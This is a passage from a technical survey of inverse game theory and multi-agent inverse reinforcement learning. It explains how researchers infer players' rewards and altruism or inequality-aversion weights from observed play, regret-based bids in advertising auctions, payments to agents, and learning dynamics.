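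Kuleshov and Schrijvers introduced the name inverse game theory in 2015. According to *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025), their work gave efficient algorithms for observers who know the game's structure and showed that the problem is NP-hard without this knowledge, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) extended efficient computation to a large class of Markov games by setting two optimisers against each other. One picks payoffs that make the observed play look rational, and the other searches for profitable deviations. Fitted to Spanish electricity markets, the paper's model predicted prices better than ARIMA, a standard forecasting method. The inferred payoffs could still be wrong, because very different payoffs can produce the same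 play.

Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used neural networks to handle games too large for earlier methods. For each player, they trained one network to distinguish the recorded moves from an imitator's, and trained the imitator to make its moves hard to distinguish. The first network contains a reward function and a separate term that absorbs potential-based shaping. Yu and colleagues assumed that the players take turns responding noisily to one another's current moves, and that for given rewards this process settles into a unique long-run pattern. They rejected Nash equilibrium because it assumes that players never choose a worse action.

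The tests used simulated agents with known rewards. In a competitive task, one agent tried to reach a landmark while another tried to stop it. The algorithm was given no information about whether the agents were partners or rivals, but the rewards it inferred had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for an earlier adversarial method.

Multi-agent adversarial IRL did less well in a later test. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which two agents can each collect private gems worth 1 or fetch a purple gem together for 6. Half of the recorded episodes showed fully cooperative play and half fully competitive play. Trained on this mixture, multi-agent adversarial IRL produced only competitive agents. It assumes a single pattern of play, so it is poorly suited to a record that mixes two. Two other methods, including the paper's own, reproduced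 both kinds of behaviour.

### One single-agent problem for each player

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided computing equilibria by applying the single-agent reduction described earlier to each player in turn, holding the others at their observed play. They proved that the observed play is then an equilibrium, up to a small error, under the learned rewards. They also proved that behaviour trained on these rewards is close to an equilibrium under the true rewards, but only for one-shot games, where no player can change the situation another will face.

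This resembles the inference that went wrong for Column, except that an observer who assumes best responses concludes that anyone who mixes must be indifferent between the options. The observer therefore infers that Column has no preference between heads and tails, which is correct as long as Row plays each with equal probability. But the true Column would always play tails against a new partner who always plays heads, and the learned reward does not predict this.

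In games with several steps, the observer must first estimate the other players' policies, and errors build up. If two players receive payoffs of up to 5 per round and the discount factor γ is 0.9, neither can earn a discounted total of more than 50. Under Fu and colleagues' worst-case bound, a 1% error in the estimated policies could change a player's total by up to 20.

Fu and colleagues first experimented with Keep-Away, a chase game like Yu and colleagues' competitive task. Agents trained on the learned rewards had a regret of 0.067, compared with 0.011 for the original agents and 41.3 for random ones. They judged this roughly equal to the alternatives they tried. The returns were less favorable, with the agent heading for the landmark averaging −6.50, compared with −3.84 for the original.

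Fu and colleagues used the game of chicken to show how misleading a well-fitting reward can be. Two drivers approach an intersection. If one goes straight and the other swerves, they get 1 and −1 respectively. Both get 0 if both swerve, and −10 if they crash. The recorded play was the equilibrium in which Row swerves and Column goes straight. From this, the method learned a reward for each driver that doesn't depend on what the other does. Row values swerving at 0.255 and going straight at −0.245, while Column values going straight at 0.267 and swerving at −0.233. These rewards explain the record with zero regret, but they describe two people with compatible tastes, when in fact Row swerved to avoid a crash. A Column driver who followed the learned reward would crash into a partner who always goes straight.

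Fu and colleagues then tested learned rewards with new players in a simulated first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Four bidders valued the item at 1.0, 1.33, 1.66 and 2.0 on average. After learning the first bidder's reward, the researchers lowered the other three bidders' average valuations by 1 and let all four reach a new equilibrium.

| How the first bidder plays | Payoff with original rivals | Payoff with new rivals |
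|---|---|---|
| Uses its true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copies its original bidding | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Uses a reward learned by a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Uses a reward with one unknown, its valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |

Against the new rivals, the neural network's reward did no better than copying the old bids. The one-number reward came close to the best possible result because Fu and colleagues had built the rules of the auction into it. A winning bidder gets its valuation minus the price, so the method only has to learn the valuation. This formula also assumes that bidders do not care what their rivals gain. If a bidder raised its bids out of spite, the method would probably attribute the higher bids to a higher valuation.

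A less restrictive solution, which Fu and colleagues left for future work, is to vary the partner, as later researchers did with simulated agents.

### What one equilibrium leaves open

Freihaut and Ramponi studied the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with the observed equilibrium. In their main example, two hunters each choose stag or hare. Hunting stag together is best for both, but a lone stag hunter does badly, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. An observer who always sees them hunt stag learns that neither would gain by switching to hare alone, but learns nothing about what each would get if the partner hunted hare.

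The feasible set therefore includes very different games. In one, each hunter prefers stag whatever the partner does. In another, the hunters get 2 each for both hunting stag and −10 each for both hunting hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 2 and the stag hunter −1. Unlike the original, this game also has equilibria in which one hunts stag and the other hare. These differences are large for someone interested in social values, because hunters in the original game cooperate only with a cooperative partner, while those in the first alternative cooperate unconditionally.

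Multiple equilibria make the reward function more ambiguous than it is in single-agent IRL. A single agent's optimal policies all earn the same total reward, so it does not matter which one the agent follows. But a game's equilibria can give players very different payoffs, and a reward function that fits one equilibrium may create or remove others. Freihaut and Ramponi propose keeping only the reward functions that support every equilibrium of the original game. This would shrink the set of candidate reward functions, but observers normally see only the equilibrium the players are in, and computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general.

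Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, asked how much data an observer needs to estimate the whole set of feasible payoffs, rather than choose among them. They assume that two players draw their moves independently from one fixed equilibrium of a one-shot game. If the equilibrium is exact, no method works in every case. For example, in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player who always cooperates with a partner who does the same has a λ of at least 2/3. A player who instead defects once in a million rounds must be indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so its λ is exactly 2/3. These two players have very different feasible sets, but no realistic record of play can distinguish them.

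Barbara and colleagues found two solutions to this problem. One is to assume that players choose any action they use with at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 1%, about 300 observations give a 95% chance of seeing a given one of those actions at least once. Beyond that, halving the error in the estimated set takes about four times as much data, and they proved that no method can do fundamentally better. The other solution is to assume that play is only approximately in equilibrium, but this takes more data as the permitted deviation shrinks. Neither approach makes the set itself smaller.

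### Noisy equilibria and the scale of rewards

Several recent theorems assume noisy play in entropy-regularised games, where each player maximises its expected reward plus 1/k times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are. The Boltzmann rule is the best policy for this objective, so players who all follow it are in a quantal response equilibrium.

When players choose noisily, the frequencies of their choices give information about how strongly they prefer one action to another, as with the taxi driver. Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate this with a stag hunt in which one player is noisier than the other and the observer knows both noise levels. The players hunt stag 78% and 89% of the time. If both have the same payoffs, these frequencies imply that stag beats hare by 3 when the partner hunts stag, and that hare beats stag by 1 when the partner hunts hare. The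 observer still doesn't know the payoffs themselves, but can rule out the misleading games in the previous example.

This works because the two hunters share one set of payoffs. In general, Freihaut and Ramponi show, the observer can recover only an average. For a one-shot game,

Σ π_B(b)·R_A(a, b) = (1/k)·ln π_A(a) + constant,

where the sum runs over B's actions b. A's behaviour fixes the left-hand side, which mixes together the rewards A would get against each of B's moves. Liu and Lin's example of a firm entering a market has the same problem. Freihaut and Ramponi also treat the noisy equilibrium as unique, which is true of zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, but not of games like the one-lane bridge.

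Identifying the rewards more precisely requires stronger assumptions. Freihaut and Ramponi can identify them up to a constant if the game is zero-sum and each reward splits into a part that depends on one player's action and a part that depends on the other's. In a one-shot game, however, splitting the rewards this way means that each player's best action doesn't depend on what the other does, which rules out the kind of interaction that made Column favour tails.

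*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* keeps the interaction and restricts the rewards differently. In a zero-sum game with m actions for one player and n for the other, the observed frequencies give m + n − 2 equations. If each player has ten actions, there are 18 equations for 100 unknown payoffs. The paper assumes that the payoffs are weighted sums of d known features and that the observer knows k. It proves that the weights are unique if and only if d of the equations are independent.

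Real observers rarely know k. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, point out that play depends only on k multiplied by the rewards, so a careful player with little at stake behaves just like a careless one with a lot at stake. To separate k from the rewards, they fix the overall size of the reward weights in advance. They then prove that the observer can recover both the weights and k if there are enough independent equations and the players do not choose completely at random. If the assumed size is wrong, the relative weights are still correct. They confirmed this in simulations where the assumed size ranged from a tenth to ten times the true one.

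An altruism weight is a relative weight, so it might seem safe from this problem. In a zero-sum game of money it is not. The other player's payoff y is always −x, so the altruism formula becomes

U = x + λ·y = (1 − λ)·x.

In a zero-sum game, altruism only shrinks the reward, so a player with λ = 0.5 and k = 2 behaves exactly like a selfish player with k = 1. The two players' payoffs amount to a single feature, so the condition about independent equations fails. A preference for efficiency cannot be detected either, because the total payoff is always the same. To measure concern for others, an observer therefore needs games in which the players can gain or lose together, which the zero-sum theorems do not cover.

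### When the players are not in equilibrium

People and learning programs are often not in equilibrium. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) gives several reasons to doubt the assumption in teams: members may be strangers who do not know one another's goals, they may misjudge those goals from what they see, and they keep adapting as they learn more. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) adds that people often coordinate in ways that Nash equilibrium rules out because it treats their choices as independent.

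Choosing the wrong equilibrium concept can badly distort the inferred values. Suppose Row and Column are selfish but noisy, with k = 1. In their quantal response equilibrium, Row plays heads 72% of the time and Column 39%. The table shows the altruism weights that different observers infer from this equilibrium play and from exact Nash play.

| How the selfish players behave | What the observer assumes | Row's inferred λ | Column's inferred λ |
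|---|---|---|---|
| Nash (heads 50% and 20%) | Nash | 0 | 0 |
| Nash (heads 50% and 20%) | Quantal response, k = 1 | 0 | −0.92 |
| Quantal response, k = 1 (heads 72% and 39%) | Nash | −4.4 | 0.17 |
| Quantal response, k = 1 (heads 72% and 39%) | Quantal response, k = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantal response, k = 1 (heads 72% and 39%) | Quantal response, k = 2 | −2.2 | 0.09 |

Column's frequencies are evidence about Row's rewards under Nash equilibrium, but about Column's own rewards under quantal response. The observer in the second row therefore makes the same mistake as the single-agent observer at the start, despite modeling both players. With k unknown, the frequencies give two equations for three unknowns, so a range of altruism weights fits.

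Quantal response is still the most common reply to the objection, and Virk and colleagues note that it often fits human behaviour better than Nash equilibrium does. It allows for mistakes but still assumes that every player is right about how often the others make them. Haile and colleagues showed that a good fit is weak evidence for the model unless the researcher restricts the form of the errors.

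Aguirre Salazar and colleagues consider two alternatives for games in which each player has two actions. One assumes a correlated equilibrium, which suits drivers who coordinate through signals or shared habits. The other assumes that each player responds noisily to the other's last move. This second assumption requires no knowledge of the other's policy and always leads to a unique long-run pattern, which removes the problem of multiple equilibria. But it also means that players never look ahead, so in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player who cooperated to keep tit-for-tat going would again look like an altruist.

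Other models limit how deeply players reason about each other. In level-k reasoning (where k counts steps of reasoning and is unrelated to the noise parameter), a level-0 player typically chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level 0, and a level-2 player responds to level 1. In the heads-and-tails game, with the noise parameter at 1, a selfish level-1 Row expects Column to play heads half the time and plays heads 82% of the time. A selfish level-2 Column anticipates this and plays heads 35% of the time. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Tian and others inferred both rewards and levels of reasoning from driving data.

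Zhang and colleagues put these models into a common form, in which each player responds noisily to what it believes the others will do. In a quantal response equilibrium, these beliefs match the others' actual policies, and in level-k reasoning they match the policies of players one level down. In practice, though, Zhang and colleagues set each player's beliefs equal to the others' observed behaviour and leave inferring the beliefs to future work. They look only for rewards compatible with the behaviour and do not claim that these are the true ones.

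Zhang and colleagues applied the method to five pairs of mice that had to go to the same place to receive a reward. In each pair, one mouse led and the other followed. The leaders' inferred reward depended mainly on their location, while the followers' rose sharply when they were close to their partner. Zhang and colleagues suggest that followers are motivated to stay near the leader. But a mouse that cared only about the reward would also have reason to stay close to a partner who knew where to go, since neither could collect it alone. The inferred reward therefore cannot show whether followers like company or stay close because it helps them get the reward.

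Wu and colleagues model the beliefs explicitly. Each player starts with a list of candidate goals for its teammate and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after every move:

new probability of a goal ∝ probability of the observed move given that goal × old probability.

The observer reconstructs these changing beliefs and then solves a single-agent problem for each player, simulating the teammate according to the player's beliefs at each moment. The observer no longer has to assume that players know each other's goals, but has to guess the list of goals they thought possible. In a simulated two-player search-and-rescue task, the method recovered rewards similar to the true ones when the list included goals close to the teammate's real ones. When the list included the opposite goals, the inference did not converge.

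An analyst can also drop assumptions about beliefs and require only that players end up with low regret, as researchers have done with bidders in advertising auctions.

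## Advertising auctions with bidders who are still learning

When someone types a query into a search engine, advertisers compete in an automatic auction for places next to the results. In the usual format, the generalised second-price auction, each advertiser bids an amount per click. The search engine multiplies each bid by a score for the ad, fills the positions from the highest result down, and charges an advertiser only when someone clicks. The price is the lowest bid that would have kept the ad in its position. Only the advertiser knows what a click is worth to it.

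Economists usually estimate this value by assuming that the bidders are in equilibrium. But new campaigns start every day, and some advertisers change their bids several times an hour. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) assumed only that bidders have low regret, meaning that they do almost as well over time as they would have with the best fixed bid. Many standard learning algorithms guarantee this in the long run. Bidders do not need correct beliefs about their rivals, and the analyst does not need to know how they learn. Bidders in a Nash equilibrium have no regret, so low regret is a weaker assumption than equilibrium.

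### The values that fit a record of bids

For each alternative bid b′, the analyst reruns the period's auctions with b′ in place of the advertiser's actual bids, leaving everyone else's bids as they were. Let ΔP(b′) be the resulting change in the advertiser's average clicks and ΔC(b′) the change in its average cost. A value per click v and an average regret ε fit the record if

v·ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε for every b′.

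In other words, the advertiser cannot have passed up clicks that were worth much more to it than they would have cost. Bids that would have brought more clicks put an upper limit on v, and bids that would have brought fewer put a lower limit. Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of pairs (v, ε) that meet this condition the rationalizable set.

Suppose an advertiser gets 100 clicks a day for $100. A higher fixed bid would have brought 120 clicks for $140, so each of the 20 extra clicks would have cost $2. A lower fixed bid would have brought 70 clicks for $55, saving $1.50 on each of the 30 clicks lost. If the advertiser has no regret, a click is worth between $1.50 and $2 to it. If we allow a regret of $6 a day, the range widens to $1.30–$2.30.

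A second advertiser also gets 100 clicks for $100, but it has varied its bids less skilfully. The higher fixed bid would have brought it 120 clicks for $130, and the lower one 70 clicks for $40. No value fits with zero regret, because v would have to be at most $1.50 for the first comparison and at least $2 for the second. The smallest regret that fits both comparisons is $6, which occurs only at a value of $1.80. Nekipelov and colleagues use the value with the smallest regret as their single best estimate. They measure regret as a share of the best attainable payoff, about 7% here, so that they can compare large and small advertisers.

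Dropping the equilibrium assumption reduces precision surprisingly little. In Nekipelov and colleagues' least demanding case, halving the error in the estimated set takes roughly eight times as much data, almost the same increase as for an earlier method that assumed equilibrium.

They applied the method to a week of data from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They chose nine accounts from one industry whose bids changed very often, probably because software was setting them. Each account contained many listings, which are individual ads with their own bids. The average bid was about 60% of the estimated value. Bidding below value can be sensible in a generalised second-price auction, since a lower position also costs less per click.

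About 30% of the listings had almost no regret, or had negative regret because their changing bids beat every fixed bid. Regret in the other 70% was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40% of the best attainable payoff. Nekipelov and colleagues interpret the first group as settled and the second as still learning. In one high-regret listing, for example, the bid climbed during the week, which might have been an experiment. They suggest that half of the listings had settled, although their figures support only 30%. High regret could also reflect a change in the value of a click, which the method assumes is constant all week. An advertiser that raised its bid on Wednesday because its clicks had become more valuable could look as if it were still learning.

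### A test with known values

Nobody outside the companies knows what a click was worth to the Bing advertisers, so the estimates are hard to check. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2018) tested the method on people whose values they had assigned. The 120 participants were split into 24 sessions of five. Each session ran one auction per second for 25 minutes, or 1,500 auctions, and participants could change their bids at any time. Each person in a session randomly received a different value per click, from 21 to 45 coins.

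Half the sessions used the generalised second-price auction and half used the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which sets prices so that bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do. In each type of auction, half the groups knew their values and the other half had to work them out from their earnings.

The bidding never converged to an equilibrium. Participants changed their bids more often as the session went on, even when they knew their values and only had to bid them. In the generalised second-price sessions, only 13.3% of the auctions were consistent with the equilibrium that one standard method assumes. The auctions still mostly gave the better positions to participants who valued clicks more, so the bids contained information about values.

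Nisan and Noti treated the first half of each session as practice and measured regret over the last 750 auctions. The highest-value bidders lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, whereas the lowest-value bidders lost more than 50%. Values were assigned at random, so differences between the people in the two groups cannot explain this gap. A low-value bidder who plays well ends up in a poor position, and they suggest that people found this frustrating and kept trying to win. The gap also makes the Bing data harder to interpret, because a listing with high regret may belong to a bidder with a low value relative to its rivals, rather than to one who is still learning.

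To estimate a person's value, Nisan and Noti tried every whole number from 1 to 60 and picked the one that gave the lowest regret. They compared these estimates with those from methods that assume equilibrium or best responses. The table shows each method's root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, as a percentage of the true value.

| Auction | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
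| VCG | Lowest regret | 23.37% |
| VCG | Average bid, assuming truthful bidding | 23.38% |
| Generalised second-price | Lowest regret | 25.51% |
| Generalised second-price | Best response to rivals' bids over the period | 28.94% |
| Generalised second-price | Equilibrium with the same prices as VCG | 30.60% |

The regret-based estimates were therefore at least as accurate as the others. Overall, only the gap between 25.51% and 30.60% was statistically significant. The tie under VCG is impressive because truthful bidding is a simple and strong prediction there. But every method did badly on low-value bidders. Under VCG, the errors were around 40% for the lowest-value bidders and 13% for the highest. In the generalised second-price auctions, the regret-based method overestimated the lowest value by an average of 37%.

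These errors are relative to participants' material payoffs, the coins they received. Some participants may have wanted to win for its own sake, an explanation Nisan and Noti also consider. If so, an estimate above the assigned value is partly right about what the person wanted, but it wrongly counts the wish to win as part of a click's value.

*A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2017) improves the estimate by averaging all the candidate values instead of using only the one with the lowest regret. Each candidate's weight falls exponentially as its regret rises. In the paper's example, the lowest-regret estimate of an unknown payoff is 13.3, but regret rises much more steeply above that number than below it. Lower values are therefore more plausible than higher ones, and the average takes this into account. This method consistently beat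 the lowest-regret estimate on the paper's data from human players.

Assuming that bidders have low regret also helps to predict their behaviour. In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) used this assumption to forecast real bids on Bing more accurately than methods that assume equilibrium. Their forecasts were about as good as those of standard machine learning when market conditions were stable, and significantly better when conditions changed. The forecasts improved further when they modelled bidders as valuing visibility as well as profit. An analyst who assumes low regret can therefore detect motives other than profit, but only if the reward function already includes them.

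*Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) predicts a bidder's choices without settling on a single estimate of the bidder's values. In its model, a bidder chooses among k options whose costs change from round to round, and the observer sees the costs but not the rewards. The observer keeps every set of values consistent with the bidder's choices so far and predicts the option that is best under the largest share of them. Each wrong prediction rules out some of these sets. If the bidder's total regret after T rounds is at most f(T), the regret from following the predictions is at most a constant times k⁴(f(T) + 1)·log T. This guarantee weakens quickly as options are added, since going from two options to ten multiplies k⁴ by 625.

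### From the value of a click to the value of another's payoff

The same test can apply to social values if an unknown altruism weight replaces the unknown value of a click. In an illustrative example with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from earlier, A cooperates in all 100 rounds and its partner B cooperates in 60.

| | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 180 | 380 |
| If A had always defected and B had played the same moves | 340 | 40 |

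By cooperating, A gave up 160 points and raised B's total by 340. A's average regret per round is therefore 1.6 − 3.4λ, or zero if this is negative. Zero regret requires a λ of at least 0.47, while an average regret of 0.2 per round allows a λ as low as 0.41. λ has no upper limit, because A never defected and so never turned down a chance to help B.

A few defections by A would put an upper limit on λ. Suppose A had defected in 10 of the 100 rounds, and B cooperated in 6 of those 10. With zero regret, λ would have to be exactly 0.47, because A would need to be indifferent between its two moves. With an average regret of 0.2, λ could be anywhere from 0.41 to 1.06. The upper limit is loose because failing to help B in ten rounds adds little to even a strong altruist's average regret over 100 rounds.

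The smallest regret can also help an analyst choose between formulas. Inequality aversion gives A a reason to match B's cooperation, but not to keep cooperating in the 40 rounds in which B defected. Because A cooperated in every round, its regret is at least 0.6 per round for any α and β that Fehr and Schmidt permit. The analyst would therefore prefer the altruism formula, which fits with no regret.

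All of these conclusions depend on holding B's moves fixed. Suppose B cooperates 60% of the time after A cooperates and never after A defects. A selfish A then earns about 1.8 per round by cooperating, 1.7 by alternating and 1 by defecting, so a patient one will always cooperate. The regret calculation gives this selfish player a regret of 1.6 per round, because it treats B's moves as fixed even if A had defected. It would therefore make selfish reciprocity look like altruism, although a patient A's behaviour is consistent with any λ above about −0.09.

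*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of regret that would avoid this mistake. Its measure, policy regret, is how much better the agent would have done by following another policy for the whole episode, with the environment responding to that policy. A selfish A has no policy regret about cooperating with this B. But calculating policy regret requires knowing what B would have done if A had defected, and a record in which A always cooperates cannot show this. The problem is probably less serious in a large advertising auction than in a game between two people, because rivals in the auction may not notice when one advertiser changes its bid.

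### Paying players to learn what they want

An observer who can pay the players doesn't have to wait for them to reveal their values. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal, such as the operator of an online platform, who knows which actions are available but not the players' utilities. A player's utilities are the rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the player gets from each combination of actions. In each round, the principal sets a payment for each action, sends each player a signal, and watches what they do. The players may use any learning method that keeps their regret low.

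Raising the payment for an action until the player switches to it is an unreliable way to infer a learner's utilities, because a learner's choices also depend on past payments. If a player has so far done much better than any fixed action would have done, it has negative regret. It can then choose badly for many rounds and still have low regret overall, so an observer can't infer its utilities from its choices in those rounds.

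Zhang and colleagues solve this for a single player by having the principal play a zero-sum game against it. The player tries to maximise its utility plus its payment, and the principal tries to minimise the same sum. Each payment must lie between 0 and 2, and the payments for all actions must average 1. After each round, the principal lowers the payment for the action the player chose and raises the others, which it can do without knowing the utilities. If one action were still the best, the player would choose it more often and its payment would fall. The average payments therefore approach values that make every action equally attractive.

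Suppose a player values its two actions at 0.7 and 0.3. The average payments will approach 0.8 and 1.2, which bring both actions to a total of 1.5. The payments differ by 0.4, which is how much more the player values the first action.

With several players, the principal studies one at a time and keeps the others' actions fixed by signaling an action to each and paying them 2 for following it. Disobeying can gain a player at most 1 in utility, which is less than the payment, so players with low regret rarely disobey. The player under study receives a separate signal. Zhang and colleagues assume that each player has low regret under each signal taken separately. Without this assumption, a player could build up negative regret while following instructions and then behave almost arbitrarily when the principal studied it.

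They prove that the principal can learn every player's utilities to within ε in a number of rounds of at most a constant times

(n·m³·M³ + n⁴·m⁴·M²·C²)/ε².

Here n is the number of players, m is the largest number of actions any player has, and M is the number of possible combinations of actions. C measures how slowly the players learn, since each player's regret after T rounds is at most C√T. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. No other method can avoid this, because smaller differences in utility can't be distinguished from the players' regret.

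Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, again search for the payment at which a player switches, but use a new signal for every test. They test two payments for the same action and count how often the player chooses it. A payment is high enough if the player chooses the action at least three quarters of the time, and too low if the player chooses it at most a quarter of the time. At least one of the two tests always gives a clear answer, and each pair narrows the possible range by at least a tenth. The number of rounds is at most a constant times M·n³·C²/ε², which grows much more slowly with the size of the game. They also extend the method to games with several moves, where the principal sees only the path of play.

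Even so, these methods need far more data than a laboratory experiment can provide. With two players, two actions each, C = 1 and ε = 0.1, a single one of Yorulmaz and Başar's later tests can take about 900,000 rounds, which is feasible for software agents but not for people. The method also requires players to restart their learning whenever they see a new signal, which people are unlikely to do.

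A principal may be unable to pay the players at all. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) considers a moderator who has no direct control over the players' incentives and instead probes the game to see how they respond.

### What payments can reveal about social values

Payments cannot reveal everything about a player's utilities. Suppose A's utility is U(a, b) when A plays a and B plays b. Adding any amount W(b) that depends only on B's action gives

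U(a, b) + W(b),

which leaves the difference between A's own actions unchanged whatever B does. Zhang and colleagues call the two games strategically equivalent. A may be delighted or appalled when B cooperates, but if A's feeling does not depend on its own move, it gives A no reason to change that move.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the principal can therefore learn only how much A gains by cooperating with a cooperator and how much A gains by cooperating with a defector. The two formulas for social preferences make different predictions about these gains.

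| Formula | Gain from cooperating with a cooperator | Gain from cooperating with a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | −2 + 3λ | −1 + 4λ |
| Inequality aversion | −2 + 5β | −1 − 5α |

Suppose the principal has learned that the gains, converted back into the game's points, are −0.5 and +1. Both imply a λ of 0.5. If the gains are instead −0.5 and −2, the first implies a λ of 0.5 and the second a λ of −0.25, so the altruism formula fails. Inequality aversion fits these gains with β = 0.3 and α = 0.2, although Fehr and Schmidt would exclude these values of α and β because α is smaller than β. With two gains, the principal can therefore test the altruism formula as well as estimate λ.

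The principal still cannot tell from the gains alone whether A prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, because B's move differs between the two. The altruism formula with λ = 0.5 values them at 4.5 and 1.5, which implies that A prefers mutual cooperation. But if A also lost 4 points of utility whenever B cooperated, it would prefer mutual defection and still have the same two gains. Any conclusion about which outcome A likes best therefore depends partly on the formula.

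Paying B to hold its action fixed also removes A's selfish reason to reciprocate, as does playing a single round against a partner whose move is already settled. If A still cooperates after learning that B's action is fixed, reciprocity does not explain the cooperation.

However, the payments themselves may matter to someone with social preferences. If A is an altruist, it will be pleased when B receives a payment, but the payment depends only on B's action and so cancels out when we compare A's own actions. If A dislikes inequality, the payment changes the comparison. A payment of 2 on the scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to 10 points for a selfish B in this game. Suppose that A knows B receives 10 points for cooperating, and that A's true parameters are α = 0.2 and β = 0.3. Leaving aside A's own payments, A values cooperating at 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 1 and defecting at 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 4. Its gain from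 cooperating is now −3 instead of −0.5, which implies a λ of −1/3 under the altruism formula, so B's payment makes A look spiteful. Keeping payments to others secret would reduce the problem, but only if A does not guess that they exist.

### Inferring values from the course of learning

An observer who can only watch has to infer more from the learning itself, because low regret alone reveals little. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that in general an observer of a low-regret learner can identify only its preferred action in each state. For example, a learner that always chooses the first of several actions has no regret whether only that action is rewarding or all of them are equally good. The observer can predict the learner's choices fairly well by assuming that it will repeat its last one. If there is only one state and rewards are between 0 and 1, acting on these predictions gives a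 total regret at most 1 higher than the learner's own.

The auction method and the altruism formula each have one unknown, which in the auction is the value of a click. The auction method gives tighter estimates because an advertiser has hundreds of possible bids, and the alternatives to the chosen bid put limits on that value. A player with two moves provides far fewer comparisons.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues infer more from a learner whose choices gradually approach the Boltzmann rule. An observer who knows k can then use the choice frequencies to estimate how strong the learner's preferences are, as with the taxi driver. The observer's estimates improve with more data, as long as the learner tries every action and its own reward estimates improve quickly enough. These results cover a single learner in a stable environment with no other players.

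Another approach is to look at how the learner's policy changes, as Sivakumar and colleagues do. Jacq and colleagues posed this problem in 2019 as "Learning from a Learner", and *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (2023) extended it to several agents. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees a series of the learner's policies and examples of its behaviour under each. The learner's early mistakes are useful because how it corrects them reveals what it is trying to achieve.

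Suppose that A cooperates half the time and that B cooperates 60% of the time, whatever A does. A's average gain from cooperating is −1.6 + 3.4λ points of utility. If A learns by small gradient steps, it changes its probability of cooperating by this gain multiplied by a step size. With a step size of 0.01, a selfish A would lower its probability from 50% to 48.4%. If the observer sees it rise to 50.1%, the gain must be 0.1 and λ must be 0.5. In this idealised case, a single update gives λ exactly, whereas a hundred rounds of cooperation gave only a lower limit. The answer is not very sensitive to the step size, since an observer who wrongly believed it to be 0.02 would still infer a λ of 0.49.

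Real observers see individual moves, not probabilities, and would need a very large number of moves to detect a change of a tenth of a percentage point. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) pools evidence from a succession of learners that start from different random points and gradually improve on the same reward function. The observer uses their successive estimates to reconstruct that function over the whole range they explore. This requires many learners with identical rewards, which is realistic for copies of a program but not for people whose social preferences differ.

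The calculation for A also assumes that A takes B's behaviour as given. If A were a selfish LOLA learner whose first step was towards cooperation, an observer using the simple formula would infer a λ above 0.47.

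## Simulated agents observed with different partners

In most of the examples so far, the observer knew the payoffs of every outcome and had to infer only how the players weighed them. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's work, the observer watches the same agents in different groups and tries to infer both what each agent wants for itself and how much it cares about others.

They call what an agent wants for itself its intrinsic reward, r. In a group of n agents, agent i acts on

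R_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a_i) + λ_i/(n − 1) · Σ r_j(s, a_j),

where s is the state, a_i is the agent's own action and the sum runs over the other agents j. With two agents, λ = 1 still means maximising efficiency, but because the formula averages over the others, with three it takes λ = 2 to give each of them full weight. If every agent has λ = −1, the game is zero-sum, and if every agent has λ = n − 1, they all want the same thing.

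Each agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and that agent's own action, so an agent can help or harm others only by changing later states. The prisoner's dilemma does not fit this form directly, because each payoff depends on both players' moves. Villin and Dimitrakakis handle this by recording both moves in the next state and delivering the payoffs one step later.

### Why one group is not enough

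Suppose two cooks share a kitchen, and one of them, A, can either pass its partner a tomato or do nothing. Passing changes A's own intrinsic reward by d and raises the partner's expected later reward by b, so A's total gain from passing is d + λ·b. A follows the Boltzmann rule with k = 1.

A passes to its partner B 62% of the time, so its gain is 0.5. If b is 1 for B, then d + λ = 0.5. A may be a selfish cook who enjoys passing tomatoes (λ = 0, d = 0.5) or an altruist who dislikes it (λ = 1, d = −0.5). More data on this pair will not distinguish the two, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

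Now A works with C, who seldom finishes a dish, so b is 0.2. A passes 43% of the time, which implies a gain of −0.3 and gives a second equation, d + 0.2λ = −0.3. The two equations have one solution, λ = 1 and d = −0.5. The selfish cook would have passed to C as often as to B.

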